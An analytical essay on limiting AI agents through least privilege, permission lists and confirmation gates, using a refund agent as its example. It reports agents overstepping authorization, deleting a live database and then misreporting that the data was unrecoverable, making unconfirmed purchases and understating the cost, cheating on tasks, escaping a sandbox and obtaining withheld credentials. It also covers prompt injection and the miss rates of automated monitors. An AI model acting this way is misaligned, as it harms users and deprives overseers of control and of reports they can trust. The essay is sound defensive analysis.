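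The grid is an improvement because it separates the calculator agent from an agent that pays $2,000 refunds unattended, although both are at L5 for autonomy. It still puts a $40 payment and a $2,000 payment in the same square, because agency depends on whether an action is hard to undo and not on how much is at stake. Neither axis measures competence. Safin and Balta treat the model's ability as a separate factor that changes which squares are workable, and they sketch the boundaries without a formula. Some placements are also debatable. Safin and Balta count the emails from the document-sorting system as easy to undo because the recipient of a misdirected one can correct the mistake, but a correction doesn't undo the disclosure of a confidential document.

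Defenders of simple scales usually argue that people can apply them consistently. At ExxonMobil, lawyers and risk staff assess systems alongside engineers, and Zheng and colleagues argue that such a group will ignore an overly complex framework or apply it unevenly. Choudhuri and colleagues also chose a simple scale, using five levels instead of the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues so that they could compare very different tasks. Two researchers independently used the scale to code the answers of 67 developers, and their agreement score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. But they were rating short written statements about what developers would accept, which is easier than rating a working agent with a dozen tools. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to study how much reviewers' ratings vary under their own framework.

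ARC shows how a scheme with many dimensions can go wrong. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility and the reach of its access, and a single 3 makes the agent high-risk. The rubric assigns full authority to execute transactions a 3 for "action authority". Yet the worked example for agents that handle purchases and payments gives action authority a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise, and arrives at a medium-risk rating. A reviewer could therefore rate the refund agent high-risk by following the rubric or medium-risk by following the example. Liu and colleagues themselves list subjective scoring as a main limitation.

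The defenders are probably right that each added dimension gives reviewers more to disagree about, but reviewers who agree that an agent is at L5 might still not know whether it does arithmetic or sends money. The shop can get most of the benefit of both approaches by keeping the five user roles, assigning one to each type of action, and recording beside it the largest possible loss, whether anyone can undo the action, and the agent's measured error rate. For refunds up to $125, the entry might read "agent pays alone, clerk can cancel until midnight, 1% error rate over the last 3,000 claims".

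## Least privilege: limiting what an agent can reach

An entry such as "agent pays alone up to $125" doesn't prevent the agent from paying $2,000 unless the payment system enforces the limit. Least privilege is an old computer security principle for choosing such limits. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on protecting data in shared computers, states that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error.

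Least privilege limits the damage from an error whatever its cause. The refund agent might overpay because it misread an order, because a customer hid an instruction in a complaint, or because its record dropped a rule, as probably happened with Yue's inbox. It might also decide that the rule didn't apply this time. Each cause needs a different fix, and none has a complete one yet. But if the payment system rejects refunds above $125, no single wrong refund can exceed that amount in any of these cases. The shop can also set this limit on the first day, before it has any evidence of the agent's competence.

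Two other principles from the same tutorial help in applying least privilege. Software should check every access, not just the first. It should also deny any access that people haven't allowed, because a list of forbidden actions works only if its writer has thought of every harmful one.

### Applying it to an agent's tools

The simplest step is to separate permission to read data from permission to change it. Fidelis Security describes a support bot that should only look up order histories but can also issue refunds, because its credential (the digital key it presents to other systems) allows more than the task needs. A read-only credential would prevent the refunds. Reading needs limits too, because an agent that can read every customer's file and send messages can leak any of those files.

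The next step is to limit what the agent can fill in when it calls a tool. If the refund tool asks for a card number and an amount, the agent can get both wrong. If it asks only for an order number and looks up the card and the price itself, the agent can't send money to a stranger. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes security guidance, similarly recommends in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* that an agent that has to write a file should get a tool that only writes files, not one that runs any command on the computer.

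Credentials should also be specific and short-lived. OWASP advises that an agent working for one user should connect to other systems as that user, not through a shared account that can open everybody's files. Credentials should expire because an agent may store one and misuse it in a later session, or an attacker may steal it. A thief can do little with a credential that covers one refund request and expires after ten minutes.

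Spending caps and rate limits restrict how much an agent can do in a given period. OWASP says rate limits reduce damage rather than prevent it, because they give people time to notice a problem.

Developers cannot list in advance every command an agent will need when it runs code, so they put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which software cannot reach other files or networks unless someone opens a route. Sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

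Limiting one agent's access does little if it can use another's. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes two ways this happens. A manager agent may give a worker all of its own access when the worker needs only a fraction of it. Or an agent with few privileges may send a plausible instruction to one with many, which then carries it out. Security engineers call the agent that carries it out a confused deputy. To avoid becoming one, an agent that can make payments has to check each request against the order records, whichever agent sent it.

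### The refund agent's permission list

For the refund agent, the shop's list could look like this:

| Resource | What the agent may do | Limit that software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Read | Only the order named in the open request |
| Refund policy | Read | No editing |
| Refunds | Pay | Original card, once per order, no more than the customer paid and at most $125 |
| Total payments | Pay until the total reaches a cap | $4,000 an hour and $45,000 a day, after which a clerk must restart payments |
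| Messages | Send | Only to the customer who made the request |
| Credential | Use | One request, for ten minutes |
| Other agents | Pass on the order number and the facts of the claim | Never the payment credential |

For larger claims, the agent puts its recommendation in a clerk's queue, and the clerk pays from a separate account.

Suppose the shop's refund account holds $500,000. If the tool accepts any card and any amount, the shop could lose all of it in a day. A limit of $125 per payment doesn't prevent this by itself, because an agent stuck in a loop can make thousands of calls overnight, and 4,000 payments of $125 would empty the account. With the daily cap, the shop can lose at most $45,000 a day.

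That is still 115 times the $392 a day that the shop expects to lose on small refunds when 1% go wrong. The shop can't set the cap much lower, because on an ordinary day it pays out 980 small refunds of $40, or $39,200. If everything goes wrong at once, the hourly cap stops payments at $4,000 until a clerk has looked.

Tying each payment to an order limits losses even further. An agent that approved every small claim it received would pay out $39,200, but the shop owed most of that anyway. If one claim in ten is invalid, the loss is $3,920. The daily cap then matters mainly when the number of claims is unusually high, for instance if a fraud ring files thousands in one day.

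None of this protects a customer whose valid claim the agent turns down, since an agent needs no special permission to refuse.

### OWASP's guidance on excessive agency

Every year or so, OWASP ranks the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) ranks excessive agency third, up from sixth in the previous edition. An application has excessive agency if it has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs. The refund agent would have too much functionality if its order tool could also edit orders, too many permissions if its credential opened every customer's record, and too much autonomy if it could pay $2,000 without involving a clerk.

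The 2026 ranking is the first to use incident data as well as experts' votes. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. The votes still count for three-quarters of the score. The votes and the incident data agreed closely on excessive agency. But a count of reported incidents doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Part of the rise is probably due to companies now using more agents.

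The document's general advice is to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, and to stop "trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help developers enforce such limits while an agent runs.

Last December, OWASP (2025) published a companion list for agents that adds a principle called least agency. Aikido, a security company, summarizes it as granting agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Auth0, which sells login software, interprets it to mean that agents should earn autonomy rather than have it by default.

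Least privilege is close to the competence rule, but the two can give different answers because least privilege depends on what the job needs and the competence rule on what the evidence supports. If the shop assigns $2,000 claims to the agent, the job requires the power to pay them, so least privilege alone would allow it even if nobody had tested the agent on such claims. And an agent with a perfect record on refunds still doesn't need access to the staff payroll. The shop should apply both rules and grant only the access that both allow.

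### Ability and conduct

The most serious objection to the competence rule is that an agent competent at a task may still overstep its bounds while doing it. Tests usually score the result, so an agent that refunded $40 to the right customer could get full marks even if it had read a dozen other people's orders along the way.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measured conduct separately. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task includes some pressure to overstep, such as a vague request, a shortcut easier than the permitted route, or more material than the agent can keep track of. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum. One agent posted sensitive code there under the user's name, then reported the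 correct fix.

The researchers ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three kinds of scaffolding. The agents overreached in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. How often a combination overreached did not correlate with the share of tasks it completed. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% with low effort, 19.1% with high). In matched tasks, agents overreached about as often when the forbidden action would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the gap could be due to chance. They overreached more under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious text for them to find (17.6%), so defending only against attackers would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

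Agents overreached in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking helps, because in most of the overreaching runs that included a question, the agent asked only after it had overreached.

Every task contains a temptation, so the 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. It may also be too low for these tasks, since Zhang and colleagues counted only the forbidden actions they had listed beforehand.

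*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and an unauthorized shortcut that looks useful. In one task, a user wants a summary of a financial report for the marketing team. One agent summarized the report and stopped, while another also read confidential board minutes and emailed the budget plans it found there. Agents overreached most often by reading more data than the task allowed, which is a reason to limit read access as carefully as write access.

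Across 13 models and 25,207 runs, models with higher success rates overreached more often (correlation 0.86). Models that completed at least 90% of tasks overreached in 43% to 61% of runs. Overreach was rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without it in 86% of the tasks.

The correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that capability causes overreach. It is based on 13 models from only five families. Within those models, successful runs were no more likely to include overreach than failed ones once Cao and colleagues controlled for family and subject area. The correlation may arise partly because weak agents don't get far enough to overreach. Llama 4 Maverick overreached in only 3% of runs but completed only 27% of the tasks. Among the six models that completed 90% to 93% of the tasks, overreach rates still varied by 17 percentage points, so something other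 than capability must matter a good deal.

The way Cao and colleagues chose tasks may also have affected the result. Their automatic check accepted a task only if an agent overreached in at least two of eight trial runs, and one of the two models used in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest overreach rate of all 13. The tasks may therefore be especially likely to make similar models overreach. Five of the 13 models are from the Qwen family, and all five have high success rates.

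The two benchmarks conflict less than their headline results suggest, because they tested different ranges of models. Zhang and colleagues tested only fairly strong models, most of which completed more than 90% of tasks. Capability therefore varied little, which would make any relationship with overreach hard to detect. Cao and colleagues found a clear trend because they included much weaker models. Neither group found that more competent models behaved better.

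Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives a more hopeful picture of the newest models. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which the agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

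Some of the most capable models available are therefore among the best behaved on this test, so capable models do not inevitably overreach. Developers' training choices probably matter more. But a model's behavior on one test is a poor guide to its behavior on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash had by far the worst result here, yet it overreached at about the average rate in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

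The competence rule survives the objection, but overreach should count as an error even when the agent completes the task. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents completed 92% of tasks, but only 75% without overreach. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed 92%, but only 40% without overreach. Counting only completed tasks would have made it look more than twice as competent as it was.

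### Why a permission holds where an instruction may not

A model may lose or misread an instruction, or give more weight to a later message. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel, with no reliable way to separate them. For example, a complaint that includes the sentence "the manager has approved a full refund" reaches the model in the same form as the shop's rules.

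The payment system enforces its $125 limit no matter how persuasive the complaint is. OWASP therefore recommends that the systems an agent connects to, rather than the model, decide what the agent may do. Their checks also work if the agent conceals what it has done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involve both overreach and deception.

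Zhang and colleagues deliberately left access controls out of their test environment, so their 19.2% is the rate when only the agent's own restraint limits it. *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* offers some evidence of how much controls would help. Dang told five leading models to cheat and found that a single fixed policy, applied to each tool call, cut successful cheating by roughly 79%. That is a good result for one policy, though Dang works for a company with a commercial interest in the subject.

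Permissions work best when they set limits a program can check, such as an amount, a recipient or a folder. In another task from Zhang and colleagues, a performer asks an AI agent to send show dates to a booking agent. The AI agent oversteps if it sends the full export, which also includes ticket barcodes, guest lists and messages from fans. A rule about who may receive email would allow either message, because both go to the booking agent. A tool that exports only dates would prevent this, but somebody would have to anticipate the need for it.

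A capable agent can also find flaws in the enforcement, as earlier versions of Mythos Preview did when they obtained credentials that staff had withheld. Limits enforced by code outside the model are more dependable than instructions given to the model, but they still need testing.

### What least privilege costs

The refund agent is an easy case because its job is narrow. Halfway through a task, a coding or research agent may need a library, database or website that nobody had listed. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent's behavior is new every time it runs, so nobody can approve it in advance. He thinks restricting agents makes them worse at finding and fixing security flaws, and that organizations should invest in noticing failures quickly instead of adding more gates.

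A company can limit what a coding agent can reach without listing everything the agent will do, which nobody can. For example, it can keep the agent away from its live customer database without predicting any of the agent's commands. Fast detection is also worth having, but it comes too late for a payment that can't be recalled or a confidential file that has already leaked.

Restrictions can also reduce overreach by making an agent less useful. When Cao and colleagues made four models plan the whole task before acting, overreach by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 61% to 8%. But among its runs without overreach, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The planning requirement changed how the agent worked, not its permissions, but an overly tight permission list could have the same effect. Anyone who tightens permissions should measure how much work the agent still completes.

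Permissions also take work to set up and maintain. Someone has to divide broad tools into narrow ones, issue separate credentials, and revise the permissions whenever the shop starts selling gift cards or changes its payment company. Some valid requests will always fall outside them. If 2% of customers need a refund to a new card because the old one has expired, the agent must pass 20 requests a day to a clerk. At $3 each for the review and the delay, that costs $60 a day, which seems reasonable for ensuring that the agent can't pay strangers. An agent that does something different every hour could have a far higher share of exceptions, and the same precaution might not be worth it.

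People may also give up on the restrictions. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their design principles because people need to apply protection correctly as a matter of routine. Yan's study of permission rules that users write themselves is relevant to how well they do this. Someone whose agent has failed three times for lack of access is likely to grant it everything, and a busy clerk may paste in the manager's password. The shop can make this less tempting by setting up the narrow list before the agent starts and giving clerks a quick way to add one permission for one request.

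## Confirmation before irreversible actions

A permission list sets in advance what an agent can do, but some actions, such as a $2,000 refund, are too useful to forbid and too risky to allow every time. The shop can handle these with a confirmation gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a person or an automated check approves the next action. Every stop takes time and attention, so gates belong mainly before actions that are hard to undo.

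### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible if people can't reasonably undo its effects. Whether they can depends on how much money and effort it takes, how long they have, and who bears any remaining loss. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a strict standard for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, whoever makes the repair must be able to do it alone, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

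Deleting a branch, a separate line of work in a shared code repository, is only sometimes reversible. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering report from March 2026, mentions an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches. Restoring a branch takes minutes if a colleague has a recent copy, but if nobody does, its owner may lose weeks of work. The command is the same in both cases, so a gate can't determine reversibility from the command alone.

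A sent email can't be undone once somebody has read it. The sender can follow it with a correction, which *Task-State Governance* (2026) classes as compensation, a second action that counterbalances the first. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but not if it leaked a customer's address, and the customer harmed by the leak had no say in whether the email was sent.

Whether a payment can be reversed depends mostly on timing. The shop can cancel a refund for free until midnight, but after that it has to ask the customer to send the money back, and some customers won't.

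Publishing a secret is the hardest of these to undo. If the agent posts the payment system's password on a public forum, someone may copy it before the shop deletes the post. The shop can change the password, which prevents further misuse but doesn't recover what a thief has already taken. If the secret is somebody's medical history, the shop can't replace it as it would a password. Waghmare and Sufi put anything deliberately sent to outsiders in the least reversible of their five classes, even if the sender can delete the message.

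Undoing an action can also do damage. In tests reported in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what someone else had added since. An undo can be incomplete too, since reverting a file on one computer doesn't retract a release that has already gone out. The paper therefore recommends describing an undo by its consequences.

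Even people who know the definitions well may disagree about particular cases. Waghmare and Sufi rated the reversibility of 536 agent tools. Sufi later reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI model proposed. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 classed the tool as less reversible. One reviewer with that much AI help can't establish which ratings were right, but a company shouldn't assume that its own list is correct. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

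### How a gate decides what to stop

A gate is a program that holds a tool call before it runs. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The gate first applies deny rules, which always block certain actions, and then allow rules, which let low-risk actions through. A person reviews the rest. The rules depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

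For the refund agent, the permission list already covers the first two steps, which leaves the larger claims for a clerk. If the clerk approves, the program should run exactly the call the clerk saw, and ask again if the amount or recipient has changed since. If the clerk refuses, the program returns the refusal to the agent, which can propose something else.

Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to test different approval gates. In 1,209 ordinary runs, a gate based on their reversibility classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a cruder gate that distinguished only between reading and writing. Their gate stopped all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, while the cruder one stopped 18, but the entire advantage came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

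### The Replit deletion and the Operator purchase

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent had been told not to proceed without human approval, and a code freeze was in effect, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the live system. The approval requirement appears to have been only an instruction to the model, with no separate mechanism to block the command until Lemkin approved it.

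The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it by hand, but he could easily have believed the agent and given up. A gate therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's account of what people can undo.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced several fixes. The company separated development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. None of these fixes was another approval prompt. Even when nobody is watching the agent, separation keeps it away from live data and better restoration makes deletions easier to undo.

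OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, could ask users to confirm an action, but the model decided when to ask. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, in which the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. People could reverse eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The reminder is easy to correct, but only if someone notices the error before the patient relies on it.

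OpenAI then trained the model to ask before it completed actions such as purchases. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Since the two figures are so close, OpenAI seems to have assumed that people catch nearly every mistake when the model asks them to confirm.

Geoffrey Fowler's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) describes a purchase that Operator made without asking him to confirm it. Fowler had asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged it in to grocery services, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards, and walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his card's app notified him of the purchase. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, but Operator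 reported a total of $19.68.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and that it was making the confirmation requirements stricter. OpenAI later gave a new version extra training on when to ask. Training may reduce the number of missed confirmations, but the shop's website will still accept an order when the model fails to ask. A card that required Fowler's approval in his banking app would have stopped the purchase even though Operator didn't ask him first.

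### How often people catch a dangerous request

Even a gate that always stops the agent is only as good as the decision made there. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

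Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this decline in attention approval fatigue. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with session length.

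Users also approve nearly all permission prompts in ordinary use. The rate is 97% for Claude Code, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding agent over one week. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so they may not reflect growing trust.

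Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous actions, because they may reject many plans for disliking the approach. A plan describes in words what the agent is about to do to their project, while a permission prompt may show a line of code in the middle of a job.

People who tire of confirmation prompts often turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

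### Replacing the person with an automated check

Auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, because such edits are easy to reverse. A separate AI model checks other actions against what the user asked for. This model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

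A stricter check also blocks more harmless actions. In the March tests, a fast first filter missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, but it also flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent.

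The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught some of them. Anthropic wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated the advice in August.

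The company also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

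This comparison is fairly weak evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have used it for safer work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm overall.

The experiment with testers is better because people and the check faced the same commands. But the testers were working on somebody else's code with nothing to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", while the 52 real cases were more ambiguous. Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted sessions. These limitations seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%, but both numbers could be quite different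 in a company whose staff are protecting their own systems.

The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Having the testers review commands as well would hardly have helped, because they refused only six of the 116 that the check allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Ghanem's covariance term is meant to capture this problem of people and the check missing the same commands.

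### When the check hands the decision back

In the same month, Yan ran an experiment that seems at first to contradict Anthropic's. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, mostly email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven were overreach, such as reading their bank transactions to help with a trip budget.

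One group of participants approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules beforehand that set each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information) to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| How participants controlled the agent | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts |
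|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Automated review | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Rules written beforehand | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Automated review did no better than approving everything, even though the model identified all seven overreaching actions without error. It could only refer them to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. Auto mode, in contrast, blocks an action itself and has the agent look for another approach.

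If Yan's model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all of the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. When the flagged actions were referred to people instead, participants completed 97% of the necessary actions but let nearly half of the overreach through. An organization that can't tolerate either kind of error needs a more accurate check or better reviewers.

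The rules did worst mainly because people seldom used them to decide anything. Participants set 81% of the rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Reading private information was never necessary during the day, so choosing "never" wouldn't have interfered with any task, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known it would be unnecessary when they wrote the rule. But choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the person is busy, even though it looks like a cautious compromise.

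Some approvals were reasonable. More than 80% of participants in the first two groups let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a step nobody had requested but many travelers would welcome. Only 21% to 30% let it announce publicly that they were traveling. The day was also simulated, with no real money or data at risk. The experiment is good evidence that referring a flagged action to a person may not stop it, but weaker evidence of how often people approve actions they would regret.

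### Why the catch rates differ so much

Yan's first group blocked about 60% of overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient.

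*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much the wording of a confirmation prompt matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer whose prompt shows only those two details has no reason to object.

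Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, and 24% when the prompt repeated the user's original restriction, listed the relevant history and stated the combined effect. With the second prompt, they also approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests (86% compared with 92%) and typically took 33 seconds to decide instead of 16.

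Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. A plain chronological log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%, and the further drop to 24% could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, though they had reason to expect that half of all requests would be unsafe. They would probably approve a larger share in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rare.

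If the prompt for a $2,000 claim reads only "Refund order 4417?", the clerk can easily approve it without checking. A better prompt would show the amount, the shop's return policy, the customer's evidence, and any earlier refunds on the same order. It should take these facts from the shop's own records, because the agent may have misunderstood them.

### Bainbridge's argument about supervision

Psychologists knew about this problem long before AI agents existed. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discussed industrial plants and aircraft in which a machine does the routine work and a person watches for faults. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

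Without the practice of running the process, an operator also gradually loses the skill to judge it, and a newcomer may never acquire that skill. And if a company installed the machine because it makes better decisions than a person, the person asked to check those decisions has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

In the review formula, the error rate p and the catch rate d fall together. Suppose the refund agent improves from one error in 100 to one in 400, and the clerks, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. Reviewing a $2,000 refund then prevents an expected loss of $1 instead of $16, a drop of fifteen-sixteenths, although the agent's errors fell by only three-quarters.

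Unlike watching a dial, approving a request requires a response before the agent can continue, but people can respond without paying attention. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can probably click "approve" 50 times in the same way, and the fall from 17% to 5% fits this explanation.

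Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for rare events that people must notice quickly, though somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. When a failure happens too fast for a person to respond, the response must be automatic and reliable. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought people should not build the process.

### What the catch rates do to the arithmetic

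A review is worthwhile when the expected loss from an error (its probability times the resulting loss) is greater than the cost of the review divided by the fraction of errors it catches. If the review catches 13.6% of errors, the expected loss must be more than about 7.4 times the cost of the review. If it catches 89%, the expected loss must be more than about 1.1 times that cost.

In the refund example so far, clerks catch 80% of errors. The next table shows how the results change with that rate, assuming the agent errs on 1% of refunds and a review costs $1.

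| Catch rate | Smallest refund worth reviewing | Expected loss that review misses on a $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 89% (auto mode) | $112 | $2.20 |
| 80% (assumed for clerks) | $125 | $4.00 |
| 13.6% (testers overall) | $735 | $17.28 |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | $2,000 | $19.00 |

An automated check should also cost much less than a dollar. If it costs two cents per refund, including the cost of false alarms, it is worth using for refunds above about $2.25.

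The formula can mislead when the catch rate is low. At 5%, reviewing a $1,500 refund is worth less than a dollar, but it still isn't safe to let the agent pay alone. The expected loss is $15, and the review barely reduces it. The shop then needs a better check before payment or a way to get the money back.

Anthropic's testers judged computer commands, so the shop can't assume that its clerks will do as badly on refunds, or that an automated check will do as well. The shop could put a few invented bad claims in the clerks' queue each week and count how many they catch. Bainbridge warned against making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The shop can avoid most of that problem by telling the clerks that some claims are tests.

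### Which actions deserve a gate, and who should hold it

Before adding a confirmation step, the shop should check whether it can make the action reversible. Holding every refund until midnight causes little trouble and lets a clerk cancel a mistake found in the afternoon. Yan suggests a similar delay for personal agents, a short countdown during which the user can stop an action. Deleted files can go to a folder that nobody can empty for 30 days. These measures help even when the person on duty has stopped reading confirmation prompts, though somebody still has to find the mistake in time.

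A gate is worth having when an action remains hard to undo and the loss would either be large or fall on someone who never agreed to the risk. Such actions should be uncommon. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, which suggests that most agents could run for long stretches without reaching one. If a gate stops the agent 50 times a day, the shop should look for gated actions it could allow, forbid or make reversible instead.

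An automated check should usually review actions first, because it costs little to run and doesn't tire as human reviewers do. It should be separate from the agent, since in Operator the same model decided to buy and failed to ask first. When the check finds with high confidence that an action is harmful, it should block the action without asking anyone. Some evidence beyond Anthropic's supports this. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where the contents of a file came from. When it could block actions, it reduced the unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

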